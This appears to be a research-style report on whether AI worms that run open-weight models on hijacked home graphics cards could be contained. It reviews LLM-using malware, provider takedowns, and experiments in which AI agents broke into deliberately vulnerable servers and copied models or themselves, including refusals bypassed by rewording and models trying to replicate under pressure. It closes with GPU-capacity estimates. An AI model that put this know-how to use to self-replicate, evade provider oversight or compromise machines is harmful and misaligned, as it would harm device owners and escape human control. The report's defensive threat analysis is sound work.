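# Could self-propagating AI agents running on hijacked home graphics cards be contained?

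## What is an AI worm that runs on its victims' computers?

An AI worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help and uses a language model, while it runs, to choose how to attack each machine. The kind discussed here runs that model on computers it has already infected, chiefly on gaming graphics cards. It needs no account with an AI company, so no company can stop it by closing one. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype that researchers at the University of Toronto and partner institutions built and let spread inside an isolated test network. To contain such a worm, defenders would have to stop the number of infected machines from growing. Eradicating it, which means bringing that number to zero, would be much harder.

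### Worms, botnets and command channels

Most malware needs someone to make a mistake, such as opening an attachment or installing a fake update. A worm spreads without anyone's help. It looks for other computers it can reach over the network, breaks into one through some weakness and installs a copy of itself, which then does the same. Because each copy can create more copies, the number of infected machines can grow like an epidemic. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A method of taking advantage of a weakness is called an exploit, and a software maker's fix for a flaw is called a patch.

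A botnet is a set of infected computers that someone can direct. Pieter Arntz of the security company Malwarebytes gives two examples in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Mirai and its descendants took over routers, security cameras and video recorders, and their operators used these devices to overwhelm websites with traffic. The operators of BADBOX 2.0 used hijacked consumer devices to route other people's traffic through the victims' internet connections. An operator needs a command channel to send instructions to the infected computers. The channel may be a server, a domain name that the malware looks up, or the other infected machines, which pass messages along. Defenders have often attacked this channel by seizing the server or by making the infected machines report to a server the defenders control, called a sinkhole.

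"Worm" describes how malware spreads, and "botnet" describes what someone can do with the infected machines afterwards. Many botnets grow without worms, and a worm can spread without a command channel, leaving no server for the police to seize. This matters for AI worms because a model on the infected machine can make decisions that an operator would otherwise have to make.

### A fixed list of exploits and a model that chooses

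A traditional worm carries a fixed list of exploits that its author chose before releasing it. Guan and colleagues argue that this has been its weak point, because the worm can no longer spread once people patch the flaws on the list. How well this defense works depends on how fast people install patches. WannaCry and NotPetya, a worm that caused more than $10 billion in damage later in 2017, both exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

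An AI worm uses a language model to choose its attacks instead of following a list. The malware gathers information about a target, such as what software it runs, and gives this to the model. The model proposes an approach and the malware tries it. If the attempt fails, the malware reports the result to the model, which can propose something else. The worm may break into one computer through an old flaw in a web server and another through a reused password, so patching the web server would not protect the second computer.

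Patching still works against an AI worm. The Toronto prototype did not discover unknown flaws. By Guan and colleagues' account, it relied on publicly disclosed but unpatched flaws, misconfigurations and other familiar kinds of weakness, so a computer with none of these would have been out of its reach. One patch, installed everywhere, was enough against WannaCry, but an AI worm requires each owner to fix whatever is wrong with their own machine. The worm can also exploit flaws that become public after its release. The prototype used published advisories to exploit three flaws that were disclosed after its model's training had ended. This flexibility makes the worm slower, because the model has to work through every target before the worm can move on.

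### Open weights and inference

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Each word takes billions of arithmetic operations, and graphics cards are good at this because they do many at once. To run the model at a useful speed, the card must also hold all or most of the parameters in its own video memory, which limits how large a model a home computer can run.

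Many people use models that run on a company's machines. Their programs send requests to a central model API, the company's online service, and receive the answers over the internet. Each program identifies itself with an API key, a secret string tied to a particular account. The company keeps the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer then has no part in what the model does and no way of knowing about it.

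### What a provider can see and cut off

A company that runs a model for others can act against malware that depends on it in several ways. It can refuse the malware's requests, through the model's training or through separate filters. It can limit the rate of requests, which would cap how many infected machines could use the model at once. It can log requests and use the logs to see what the malware is being used to do. It can also revoke the access key or close the account. Revoking the key cuts off every copy of the malware that carries it from the model, without anyone having to touch the victims' computers or even know where they are.

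Malware from 2025 shows these powers at work, though unevenly. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, which Google's threat researchers found in early June of that year. It used an API key written into its code to ask Gemini, Google's model, for new versions of that code that antivirus programs would not recognise. One variant was meant to have itself rewritten every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, which makes it the closest of that year's cases to an AI worm. It was still not very close, because its author had switched off the self-rewriting function in the samples Google examined, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled what it calls the "assets" behind the activity, without listing them, and because it runs Gemini, it could also use what it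 had learned to train the model to refuse such requests. Since the key was written into the code, revoking it would have cut off every copy of that version from the model.

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official and carried LAMEHUG as an attachment. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the malware sent fixed text descriptions of what it needed to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model hosted by Hugging Face, and ran the commands that came back. These collected information about the computer and copied documents, which the malware then sent out. CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to APT28, a group controlled by Russian special services according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*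 (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency above CERT-UA. Google, which tracks LAMEHUG as PROMPTSTEAL, called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations, and thought the attackers had probably stolen the access tokens.

Hugging Face could have logged the requests and revoked the tokens, but neither CERT-UA nor Google reports that it did. The model LAMEHUG used, Qwen2.5-Coder, is open-weight, so using it did not require a provider. The attackers relied on one because it was convenient.

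The fullest record of a provider's intervention is about an operation that did not use a worm. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic could see this from activity on its own service. At the peak, it received thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, faster than any person could send them. The mismatch between the data going in and the text coming out indicated that the model was sifting stolen information rather than writing explanations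 for someone to read.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans cut off the attackers' use of the model but could not undo the break-ins, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed its continuing access to the breached systems to other teams. The model had failed to refuse at the outset because the operators posed as employees of security firms who were testing defences, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them.

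A provider can therefore block attackers, but not instantly or completely. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Yet Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks. A stolen key is harder for a provider to handle because the account belongs to an innocent customer. QUIETVAULT, another program in Google's 2025 survey, poses a similar problem. It stole login credentials and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more. Such tools usually call a hosted model on the owner's account, so the provider would still receive the requests, but under the victim's name.

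Malware that depends on a provider is also easier for other defenders to find, because it has to carry its API keys and its prompts (the instructions for the model). The security company SentinelOne searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious files, for strings in the format of API keys. It found more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 distinct keys, according to its report *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by accident, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, but the researchers found previously unknown malware by also searching for prompts. An AI worm with its own model would still contain prompts, but no provider's key.

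PromptLock was an early example of malware built around such a model. The security company ESET reported it in August 2025 as ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that its operator can demand payment. ESET found that it used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through a free program for running models on one's own hardware. Researchers at New York University then identified it as their own laboratory prototype, and Google also lists it as a proof of concept. While the program ran, the model wrote short scripts that searched the disk, copied files out and encrypted them, on both Windows and Linux. Google's description includes no means of spreading, so PromptLock was not a worm. But OpenAI could do nothing about this use of its model, because there was no account to close and no requests reached its servers.

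If malware that spreads runs on a model like that, the provider loses all of its controls at once. Guan and colleagues call such controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm, which is correct as far as stopping its spread is concerned. The model's own training to refuse offers little protection, since an attacker who controls the computer it runs on can get around it. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, note that an AI worm could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub. A worm that downloads them still depends on the hub, whose operator could restrict access.

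### A criminal's worm or a runaway model

A person might launch such a worm, for money or on behalf of a state, or an AI system might begin copying itself against its developer's wishes. Researchers call the second possibility autonomous replication and adaptation, which Zhou and Freeman describe as a model deploying and spreading itself without human control. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, whom Arntz cites, thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are the bigger threat at present. The 2025 cases fit that view, since humans operated LAMEHUG and the espionage campaign and wrote PROMPTFLUX.

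Who or what started the worm, and why, makes little difference to containing it. It can infect only vulnerable machines, and it can run its model only on those with enough video memory. How fast it spreads depends on how long each attack takes, and defenders have to clean or disconnect machines faster than it infects new ones.

The differences between a criminal's worm and a runaway model are mostly minor. Police can arrest a criminal, who may also want a command channel to profit from the infected machines, and defenders can seize that channel. With a runaway model, there is no one to arrest and there might be no command channel. But the distinction is not sharp, because a criminal can also lose control of a worm. Once the Toronto prototype was running, it needed no further instructions from the people who had started it.

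### Has anyone seen one outside a laboratory?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an AI worm spreading on its victims' own hardware outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues state that the Toronto prototype never left its isolated network. In experiments that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman used simplified tests to study cheap household devices such as television boxes. Arntz points out that the experiments did not produce a model that was both capable enough to complete the whole process and small enough to run on those devices. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

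The absence of a confirmed case is reassuring only to the extent that such a worm would be noticed. AI providers were well placed to notice the 2025 malware that called their models. A worm that ran its own model would leave nothing in any provider's logs, so antivirus companies, network operators and the owners of infected machines would have to detect it. But it would have to copy the model's weights, a very large file, onto many of the computers it took over, and Arntz expects transfers of that size to make such a worm easier to detect.

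## How well can AI agents copy themselves between computers?

Besides moving a large file, an AI worm must break into a computer, copy its software there and start the copy. To work without an AI provider, it must also run a language model on some of the computers it takes over. By late 2026 researchers had watched AI agents do each of these things, and occasionally all of them in an unbroken sequence. (An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results.) Success rates ranged from zero to more than 80 percent, depending on the model and on how much of the job the researchers had already done for it. In every case the researchers had deliberately left the targets open to attack.

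### The parts before the whole

Until 2026, researchers mostly tested the steps separately. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, which Britain's AI Security Institute uses to judge how close AI agents are to spreading on their own. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but that they could already do many parts of the process and were improving rapidly.

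Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that RepliBench scores its tasks separately and never joins them into one. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do in a complete attempt, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

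Another 2025 experiment, by Xudong Pan and colleagues, did combine the copying steps. According to Air and colleagues, an agent using Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, replicated itself in 70 percent of trials. But Pan and colleagues had given the agent direct access to the target, so they showed that a fairly small open-weight model could install a copy of itself and did not test whether it could break in.

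### Spreading through a mock company network

The Toronto prototype had to find its own way into other computers. Guan and colleagues set up a mock company network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). The machines ran Linux or Windows Server and stood in for servers, workstations and small connected devices such as cameras. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Eleven of these weaknesses came from the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Others were mistakes that administrators make, such as leaving a default password in place. The worm started on one attacking machine with no information about the network and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

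On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness in 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator rights on 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 is 70 percent of the 33 machines. It is 73.8 percent of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.) The copies made further copies, for an average of about five generations and at most seven. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, the researchers used both its logs and direct inspection of the machines to confirm that a copy was running.

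The worm identified the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts, but only 44 percent of its attempts to exploit one succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code or misused a tool. The worm still reached most of the network because it had a week and because one copy could try again where another had failed, so a single failed attack is little reassurance to a defender. Frequent failures do give defenders many chances to notice the worm, but nobody was looking for it in this experiment.

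The worm's success rate also varied with the kind of weakness. It turned an ordinary account on a Linux machine into an administrator's in 72 percent of cases. Its success rates were between 34 and 49 percent for the equivalent step on Windows, attacks on web applications and attacks using passwords. Guan and colleagues attribute the lower rate on Windows partly to training data, since most written advice about administering Windows assumes the reader will click through menus, while the worm has to type commands.

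On the three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded, a higher success rate than overall. The researchers gave the worm public instructions for exploiting two of the three flaws.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88 percent of the time. The researchers had helped considerably with this step because the model kept making errors when it installed the software on its own. They wrote tools that did the routine work and left the model to handle any problems. They also credit much of the worm's overall performance to the software around the model, and have withheld its details. The model was an unnamed open-weight one from 2025, which they had not trained further.

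### Where the Toronto worm did its thinking

None of the 20.4 machines ran its own model. Guan and colleagues had 30 graphics cards, too few to equip 15 networks at once, so all the runs shared them as a pool. Five of the 33 machines in each network were treated as having a graphics card, but no card was attached. When the worm took over one of these machines, it started further copies, which also used the pool. The researchers compare the pool's capacity to that of a worm that has already captured a few machines with suitable cards. They warn that their worm may therefore have spread faster than one that starts with a single card. Even so, it took about five days to reach half the network.

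They also describe a worm with no single point of failure, whose surviving copies would carry on if defenders disabled some of the infected machines. In the main runs, however, each copy passed its requests for the model back to the copy that had created it, and so on up to the first attacking machine, which sent them to the pool. Disconnecting that first machine would have cut off every copy from the model. The prototype's design may well allow for several independent sources of reasoning, but these runs did not test that.

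Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, on machines with real graphics cards. The worm had to copy itself to a machine, get the language model running on the card and start a copy that used that model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8 percent. In 30 of the 32, it at least started a copy that relied on a model running elsewhere. Installing the model was therefore the harder part, and the researchers attributed the failures largely to the fragility of their own software. The worm began each trial with administrator access, so its success rate would be lower if it also had to break into the machine.

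The network was also close to ideal for a worm. Every machine had a weakness that the worm could exploit, and every machine could connect to every other, whereas a well-run company would divide its network into sections. There was no antivirus program, no active firewall and no endpoint detection, which is software that watches a computer for suspicious behaviour. Guan and colleagues say they measured how well the worm could reason about individual weaknesses. They did not test whether it could find rare targets on a mostly secure network or survive when someone was trying to stop it, so their success rates should not be applied to the internet at large. The experiment does show that a model small enough for one graphics card can direct a worm through a network of dissimilar machines, which earlier assessments of such models had given little reason to expect.

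### Carrying the model from server to server

Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research combined the two parts that the Toronto researchers had tested separately. In their experiments, published in May 2026, an agent had to break into a server and leave a working language model on it. The server ran a web application with one planted flaw. The agent had to find and exploit the flaw, obtain login details, take control of the server, transfer the model's weights and start the model. The largest model's weights were about 119 gigabytes. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

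The table shows results for seven models on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused to take part. The number before the "B" in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the server | Left a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 13% |
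| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 | 81% |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent took nine months, from the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to that of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4 already took control of the server in every run, so the gains came from the later steps of transferring the weights and getting the copied model to answer. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 generally transferred them but could seldom get the model to answer, and Opus 4.6 mostly managed both. OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 left no working copy in 132 runs between them, while GPT-5.4 left one in 12 of its 36 runs.

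The researchers had Claude and GPT install the largest Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are on their developers' servers, out of the agent's reach, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Air and colleagues treat these results as an indication of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, so their results matter more for this report. The best of them, which was also the smallest at 27 billion parameters, succeeded in a third of its 48 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 47 percent.

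Leaving out refusals raises the success rate considerably for some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and counting these as failures lowers its success rate from 19 to 7 percent. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate falls from 33 to 27 percent. Refusals were not a dependable obstacle, since the same model would refuse or comply depending on how the researchers worded the task. The higher figures are therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker would face.

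Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one set of trials, they restarted a saved copy of the largest Qwen model and pointed it at a new server with a different flaw. It left a working copy there in 10 of 114 runs. A copy from that second round then succeeded in 6 of 94 runs against a third set of targets. These copies took control of the new server more than 90 percent of the time, and nearly all the failures came afterwards. The agent that had broken in was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, but it failed to start one in 111 of the 197 runs that got that far. When a second agent did start and then failed, the researchers report, it had usually run out of working memory or a transfer had timed out. Neither obstacle is likely to last long. On the first target, Qwen3.6-27B started its second agent in 27 of 28 cases, and Opus 4.6 mostly managed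 the transfer and start-up that Opus 4 had failed to complete.

In one demonstration, researchers used four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian server and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American server, installed a copy of itself there and started it. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and a third copy reached India. Each target had a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was still working when the researchers then ended the experiment. This shows that an unbroken chain is possible but not how often one would succeed, and the other trials suggest that most would break early. When the researchers had agents start the next attack themselves in the main test set-up, only 3 of 48 runs ended with a working copy.

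Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the systems were vulnerable on purpose, which Air and colleagues acknowledge. Each application had one easily exploited flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real company would probably have. Each also stored its server's login details where an intruder could read them, which real applications rarely do. The instruction named the target, and the researchers arranged the servers so that the next one was always at the same address. On the internet, a worm would have to search for servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a large enough graphics card. Air and colleagues did not test this search, which they think would probably be the main bottleneck.

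### Cheap devices and open doors

In Anthropic's experiments of October 2026, Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a model could run and spread on hardware at the opposite end of the range, household gadgets with little memory and no proper graphics card. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split the model so that each box ran a small part of it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

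The model ran on the television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.) At that speed, a paragraph of 200 tokens takes more than eight minutes, and the Toronto worm needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target. The researchers also set up the boxes by hand, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, and nothing spread between them. The same article cites an estimate by Zhou and Freeman that two million such devices, roughly the peak size of a botnet called Kimwolf, would together do the work of about 40 H100s, a type of graphics card found in data centres. Such low computing power per device helps explain why a home computer with a gaming card would be a more useful victim than a television box.

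Zhou and Freeman tested whether a worm could spread across eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. They placed the worm on one computer and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed all the steps. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them.

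量子位 reports that GLM-5.2 was installing a separate model with 8 billion parameters, not a copy of itself, while GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere. A real worm built this way would depend on the computer running the larger model, and defenders could look for that computer.

GLM-5.2 also didn't have to break in, because the machines accepted commands through a debugging connection for developers that the researchers had left without a password. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers call their results an upper bound for this reason. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, accused Anthropic of designing the experiment to succeed and wrote that it still "failed to demonstrate the headline". He objected to the missing password, to the use of Anthropic's own test software to launch the agents,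 and to the agents' explicit instructions to spread.

Kurtzer is right about the password, which matters a good deal because the Toronto worm failed most often at breaking in. The instructions matter less, because a criminal would also tell a worm to spread. The objection to them is fair if the worry is a model that spreads against its developer's wishes, and the evidence on that risk is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a report by the AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers.

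Zhou and Freeman claim less in their headline than Kurtzer's criticism implies. Their title says that AI models "may be" capable of replicating without a data centre, and Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The disagreement is mainly about what to expect next. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which was still a few weeks away in early December. Even if that happens, a small model will have matched GLM-5.2 only on a test without passwords, and it would still have to get into real devices.

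The forecast matters less than it seems to for computers with good graphics cards. Qwen3.6-27B is below Zhou and Freeman's limit of 30 billion parameters, and by May 2026 it had already broken into servers, installed itself and continued from there. This does not contradict Anthropic's finding that small models cannot yet combine the steps, because Air and colleagues' servers were ordinary Linux machines with powerful cards, on which installing a language model is routine, whereas cheap household devices are awkward and unfamiliar. A home gaming computer is in between, probably closer to the server.

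### Has anyone tested home graphics cards?

None of the experiments in which an agent spread from machine to machine used a home graphics card. The cards in the Toronto pool were A100s, made for data centres, and RTX PRO 6000s, made for professional workstations. Guan and colleagues' model fits on a single card with 80 gigabytes of video memory, far more than a gaming card has. They count only data-centre and workstation cards in their estimate of how many suitable cards exist. Air and colleagues used A100s and H100s, also with 80 gigabytes each.

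Air and colleagues nevertheless write that Qwen3.6-27B "runs on consumer-grade hardware". They rely on a threshold from the research organisation Epoch AI, under which the RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, can run models of up to 40 billion parameters. It is reasonable to infer that the model fits on the card, but an agent also needs video memory to keep track of a long task, and running out of memory was already a common cause of failed copying on much larger cards. The 33 percent success rate on an A100 may not hold on a card with less than half the memory.

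The closest thing to a direct test is another of Anthropic's experiments, in which Zhou and Freeman had an agent with a 9-billion-parameter model set up a language model on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight. According to 量子位, the model to be installed was Llama 3.1 8B, and the hardware included a Mac, a Jetson Nano (a small Nvidia computer) and an RTX 4090 gaming card. So an agent has probably got a model running on a home graphics card without human help. However, it did not have to break into the computer first, and the model it installed was much smaller than the one copied from Canada to India.

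Most gaming computers run Windows, but all five machines in the Toronto network that counted as having a graphics card ran Linux, as did Air and colleagues' four servers. The Toronto worm had more trouble gaining administrator rights on Windows. Gaming computers also usually sit behind a home router that blocks unrequested connections from the internet, while the servers in the four-country chain accepted connections from anywhere. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public experiment in which an AI agent broke into a Windows gaming computer, installed a model on its graphics card and used that model to attack the next computer.

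## How many home computers could run the model?

Probably between 150 and 200 million desktop computers have a separate graphics card. Perhaps 25 to 65 million of those cards could hold a language model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model that broke into a server and copied itself there in Air and colleagues' tests. Counting all of these cards would overstate the danger, because a worm could use only those in computers that are switched on and that it can break into. Nobody appears to have measured how many that is.

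### Why video memory is the limit

To work out how much memory a model's parameters take up, multiply the number of parameters by the number of bits that store each one, then divide by 8, because a byte has 8 bits. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter. People with smaller cards round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which makes the model much smaller and somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up

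27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes,

or 13.5 gigabytes. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes.

The model also needs working space, which grows with the length of the text it is processing, and Windows uses some video memory for the display. The 27-billion-parameter model would leave 66.5 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte card, the size the Toronto model was designed to fit, but only 2.5 gigabytes on a 16-gigabyte gaming card, which is tight for a long task.

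The estimates below depend heavily on the choice of 4 bits. At 8 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model would need 27 gigabytes, more than almost any gaming card has. Researchers with 80-gigabyte cards don't need to shrink it, because those cards can hold it at the full 16 bits (54 gigabytes). The largest model that Air and colleagues tested had 122 billion parameters and took up about 119 gigabytes, or just under 8 bits per parameter. There appears to be no published test of how well a 4-bit version breaks into computers, so the estimates assume, in the attacker's favour, that it would do as well as the original.

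A computer can run a model that is too large for its video memory by keeping part of the model in ordinary memory. A model can also be split across several machines, as Zhou and Freeman did with 15 television boxes. Both methods are much slower than running the whole model on one card.

### How many graphics cards are in use

Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million add-in boards, the separate graphics cards that go into desktop computers, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. The 10% increase implies about 11.4 million in the first quarter. The firm counted 11.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to the trade outlet I-Connect007, and 12.0 million in the third quarter, according to Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025). Shipments over the four quarters total about 47 million.

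The firm's announcements forecast the number of cards in use but don't give a current count. Peddie expects 193 million in 2030. Earlier forecasts were lower, and the one for 2029 rose from 152 million to 172 million between consecutive quarterly reports, so none is precise. But 193 million is a reasonable order of magnitude for today, since it equals about four years of shipments at the current rate and many people keep a card for longer than that. The most common card on Windows computers with Steam, the online games shop, dates from 2021, according to BottleneckPC's *Steam Hardware Survey August 2026* (2026).

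These figures leave out laptops and include some cards in offices. Leaving out laptops makes little difference for the larger model. Three of the 15 most common graphics chips in the August survey were laptop chips, and none of those had more than 8 gigabytes of memory. But many laptops could run the 9-billion-parameter model.

### How many cards could hold the model

The best public evidence on video memory comes from Valve's monthly survey of Steam users' computers. The table gives the survey's shares for August 2026, as BottleneckPC reports them, and the memory that each model would leave free at 4 bits per parameter.

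| Video memory | Share of Steam computers | Left free by a 9-billion model | Left free by a 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 25.74% | 3.5 GB | Does not fit |
| 12 GB | 12.99% | 7.5 GB | Does not fit |
| 16 GB | 26.92% | 11.5 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 24 GB | 5.41% | 19.5 GB | 10.5 GB |
| 32 GB | 1.34% | 27.5 GB | 18.5 GB |

The other 28 percent of computers have 4 gigabytes or less, or a less common size such as 6 gigabytes. If the table is accurate, about 34 percent of Steam computers could hold the 27-billion-parameter model and at least 72 percent could hold the smaller one.

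The 16-gigabyte share is probably too high. It was only 6.8 percent in August 2025, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular*, and a year's shipments replace only about a quarter of the desktop cards in use. A rise of 20 percentage points in a year would have required roughly four in five new cards to have 16 gigabytes. Yet only 11 of the 26 recent models on sale that BottleneckPC looked at have that much, and several of the best-selling cards have 8 or 12. Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, suspects that the survey includes computers whose graphics chip shares the main memory, or records main memory as video memory.

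Part of the jump could also be a correction, because the earlier share may have been too low. In early 2026 Valve fixed a fault that had misreported the memory of some cards, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*. Valve also changed the survey to list a computer with several graphics chips under the chip with the most memory.

The August table is safer to use than the November survey, the latest as of early December, though it still needs a wide margin for error. The memory figures changed so sharply in November that Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspects a sampling error or a change in how Valve detects memory. According to *Zmiana warty na Steamie*, a report from the Polish games site GRYOnline.pl, eight gigabytes is again the most common size, and Valve has probably changed its method.

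If 16-gigabyte cards still made up only 6.8 percent of the total, about 13.5 percent of cards would be large enough for the 27-billion-parameter model. That would be 26 million of the 193 million desktop cards, compared with 65 million using the August figures. About 13 million cards would have at least 24 gigabytes, which would leave comfortable working space. If the model needed 8 bits per parameter to keep its skill, only the 32-gigabyte cards would be large enough, and there are about 2.6 million of them. The 9-billion-parameter model would fit on some 140 million cards, but nobody has shown a model of that size breaking into a computer and copying itself.

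These estimates treat desktop card owners as if they were Steam users, which is only roughly true. Steam users are mostly people who play games. According to Judd, 72.3 percent of their computers had an Nvidia graphics chip in November, and nearly all of Nvidia's PC chips are separate from the main processor. Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* forecasts that only 25 percent of PCs in general will have a separate graphics chip, so applying Steam's percentages to every PC would greatly inflate the result. Applying them only to desktop cards is fairer, though errors remain in both directions. Office computers often have cheaper cards than gamers' computers do, but the Steam survey also includes computers with no separate card, which lowers the share with plenty of video memory.

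Computers with shared memory are harder to count. In recent Macs and handheld gaming computers, the graphics chip uses the same memory as the rest of the computer, so a machine with enough memory can run a large model without a separate card. Valve's combined table includes Macs, but there seems to be no public count of shared-memory computers by how much of their memory a model could use. A machine with 16 gigabytes in total would have little room for a 13.5-gigabyte model, because the operating system and the owner's programs also need memory. If Lilly is right about the survey, many of the apparent 16-gigabyte cards are in computers like that. Macs with 24 gigabytes or more are better candidates and would add to the 65 million, so that figure is a ceiling for desktop cards only.

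### How many an attacker could reach

Home routers block unrequested connections, so a worm searching the internet would find the router instead of the gaming computer behind it. Some owners weaken this protection by opening their router to incoming connections for games or remote access. Otherwise, the worm would need another way in, such as an infected device on the same home network or a program that the owner installs.

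Home routers would also limit the agents after an infection. In the Toronto design, infected devices that are too weak to run a model send their requests to an infected machine with a graphics card. A home router would normally block such requests if they came from the internet. A hijacked gaming computer might therefore be able to run the model for itself but be of little use to infected devices elsewhere.

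Home computers also spend much of the day switched off or asleep. For example, if gaming computers were on for an average of six hours a day, about 16 million of the 65 million would be running at any moment. For some of that time, the owner would be playing a game, which needs the same video memory as the model. Downtime also hinders defenders, because they cannot clean a computer that is off, and an infection can resume when the owner turns it back on.

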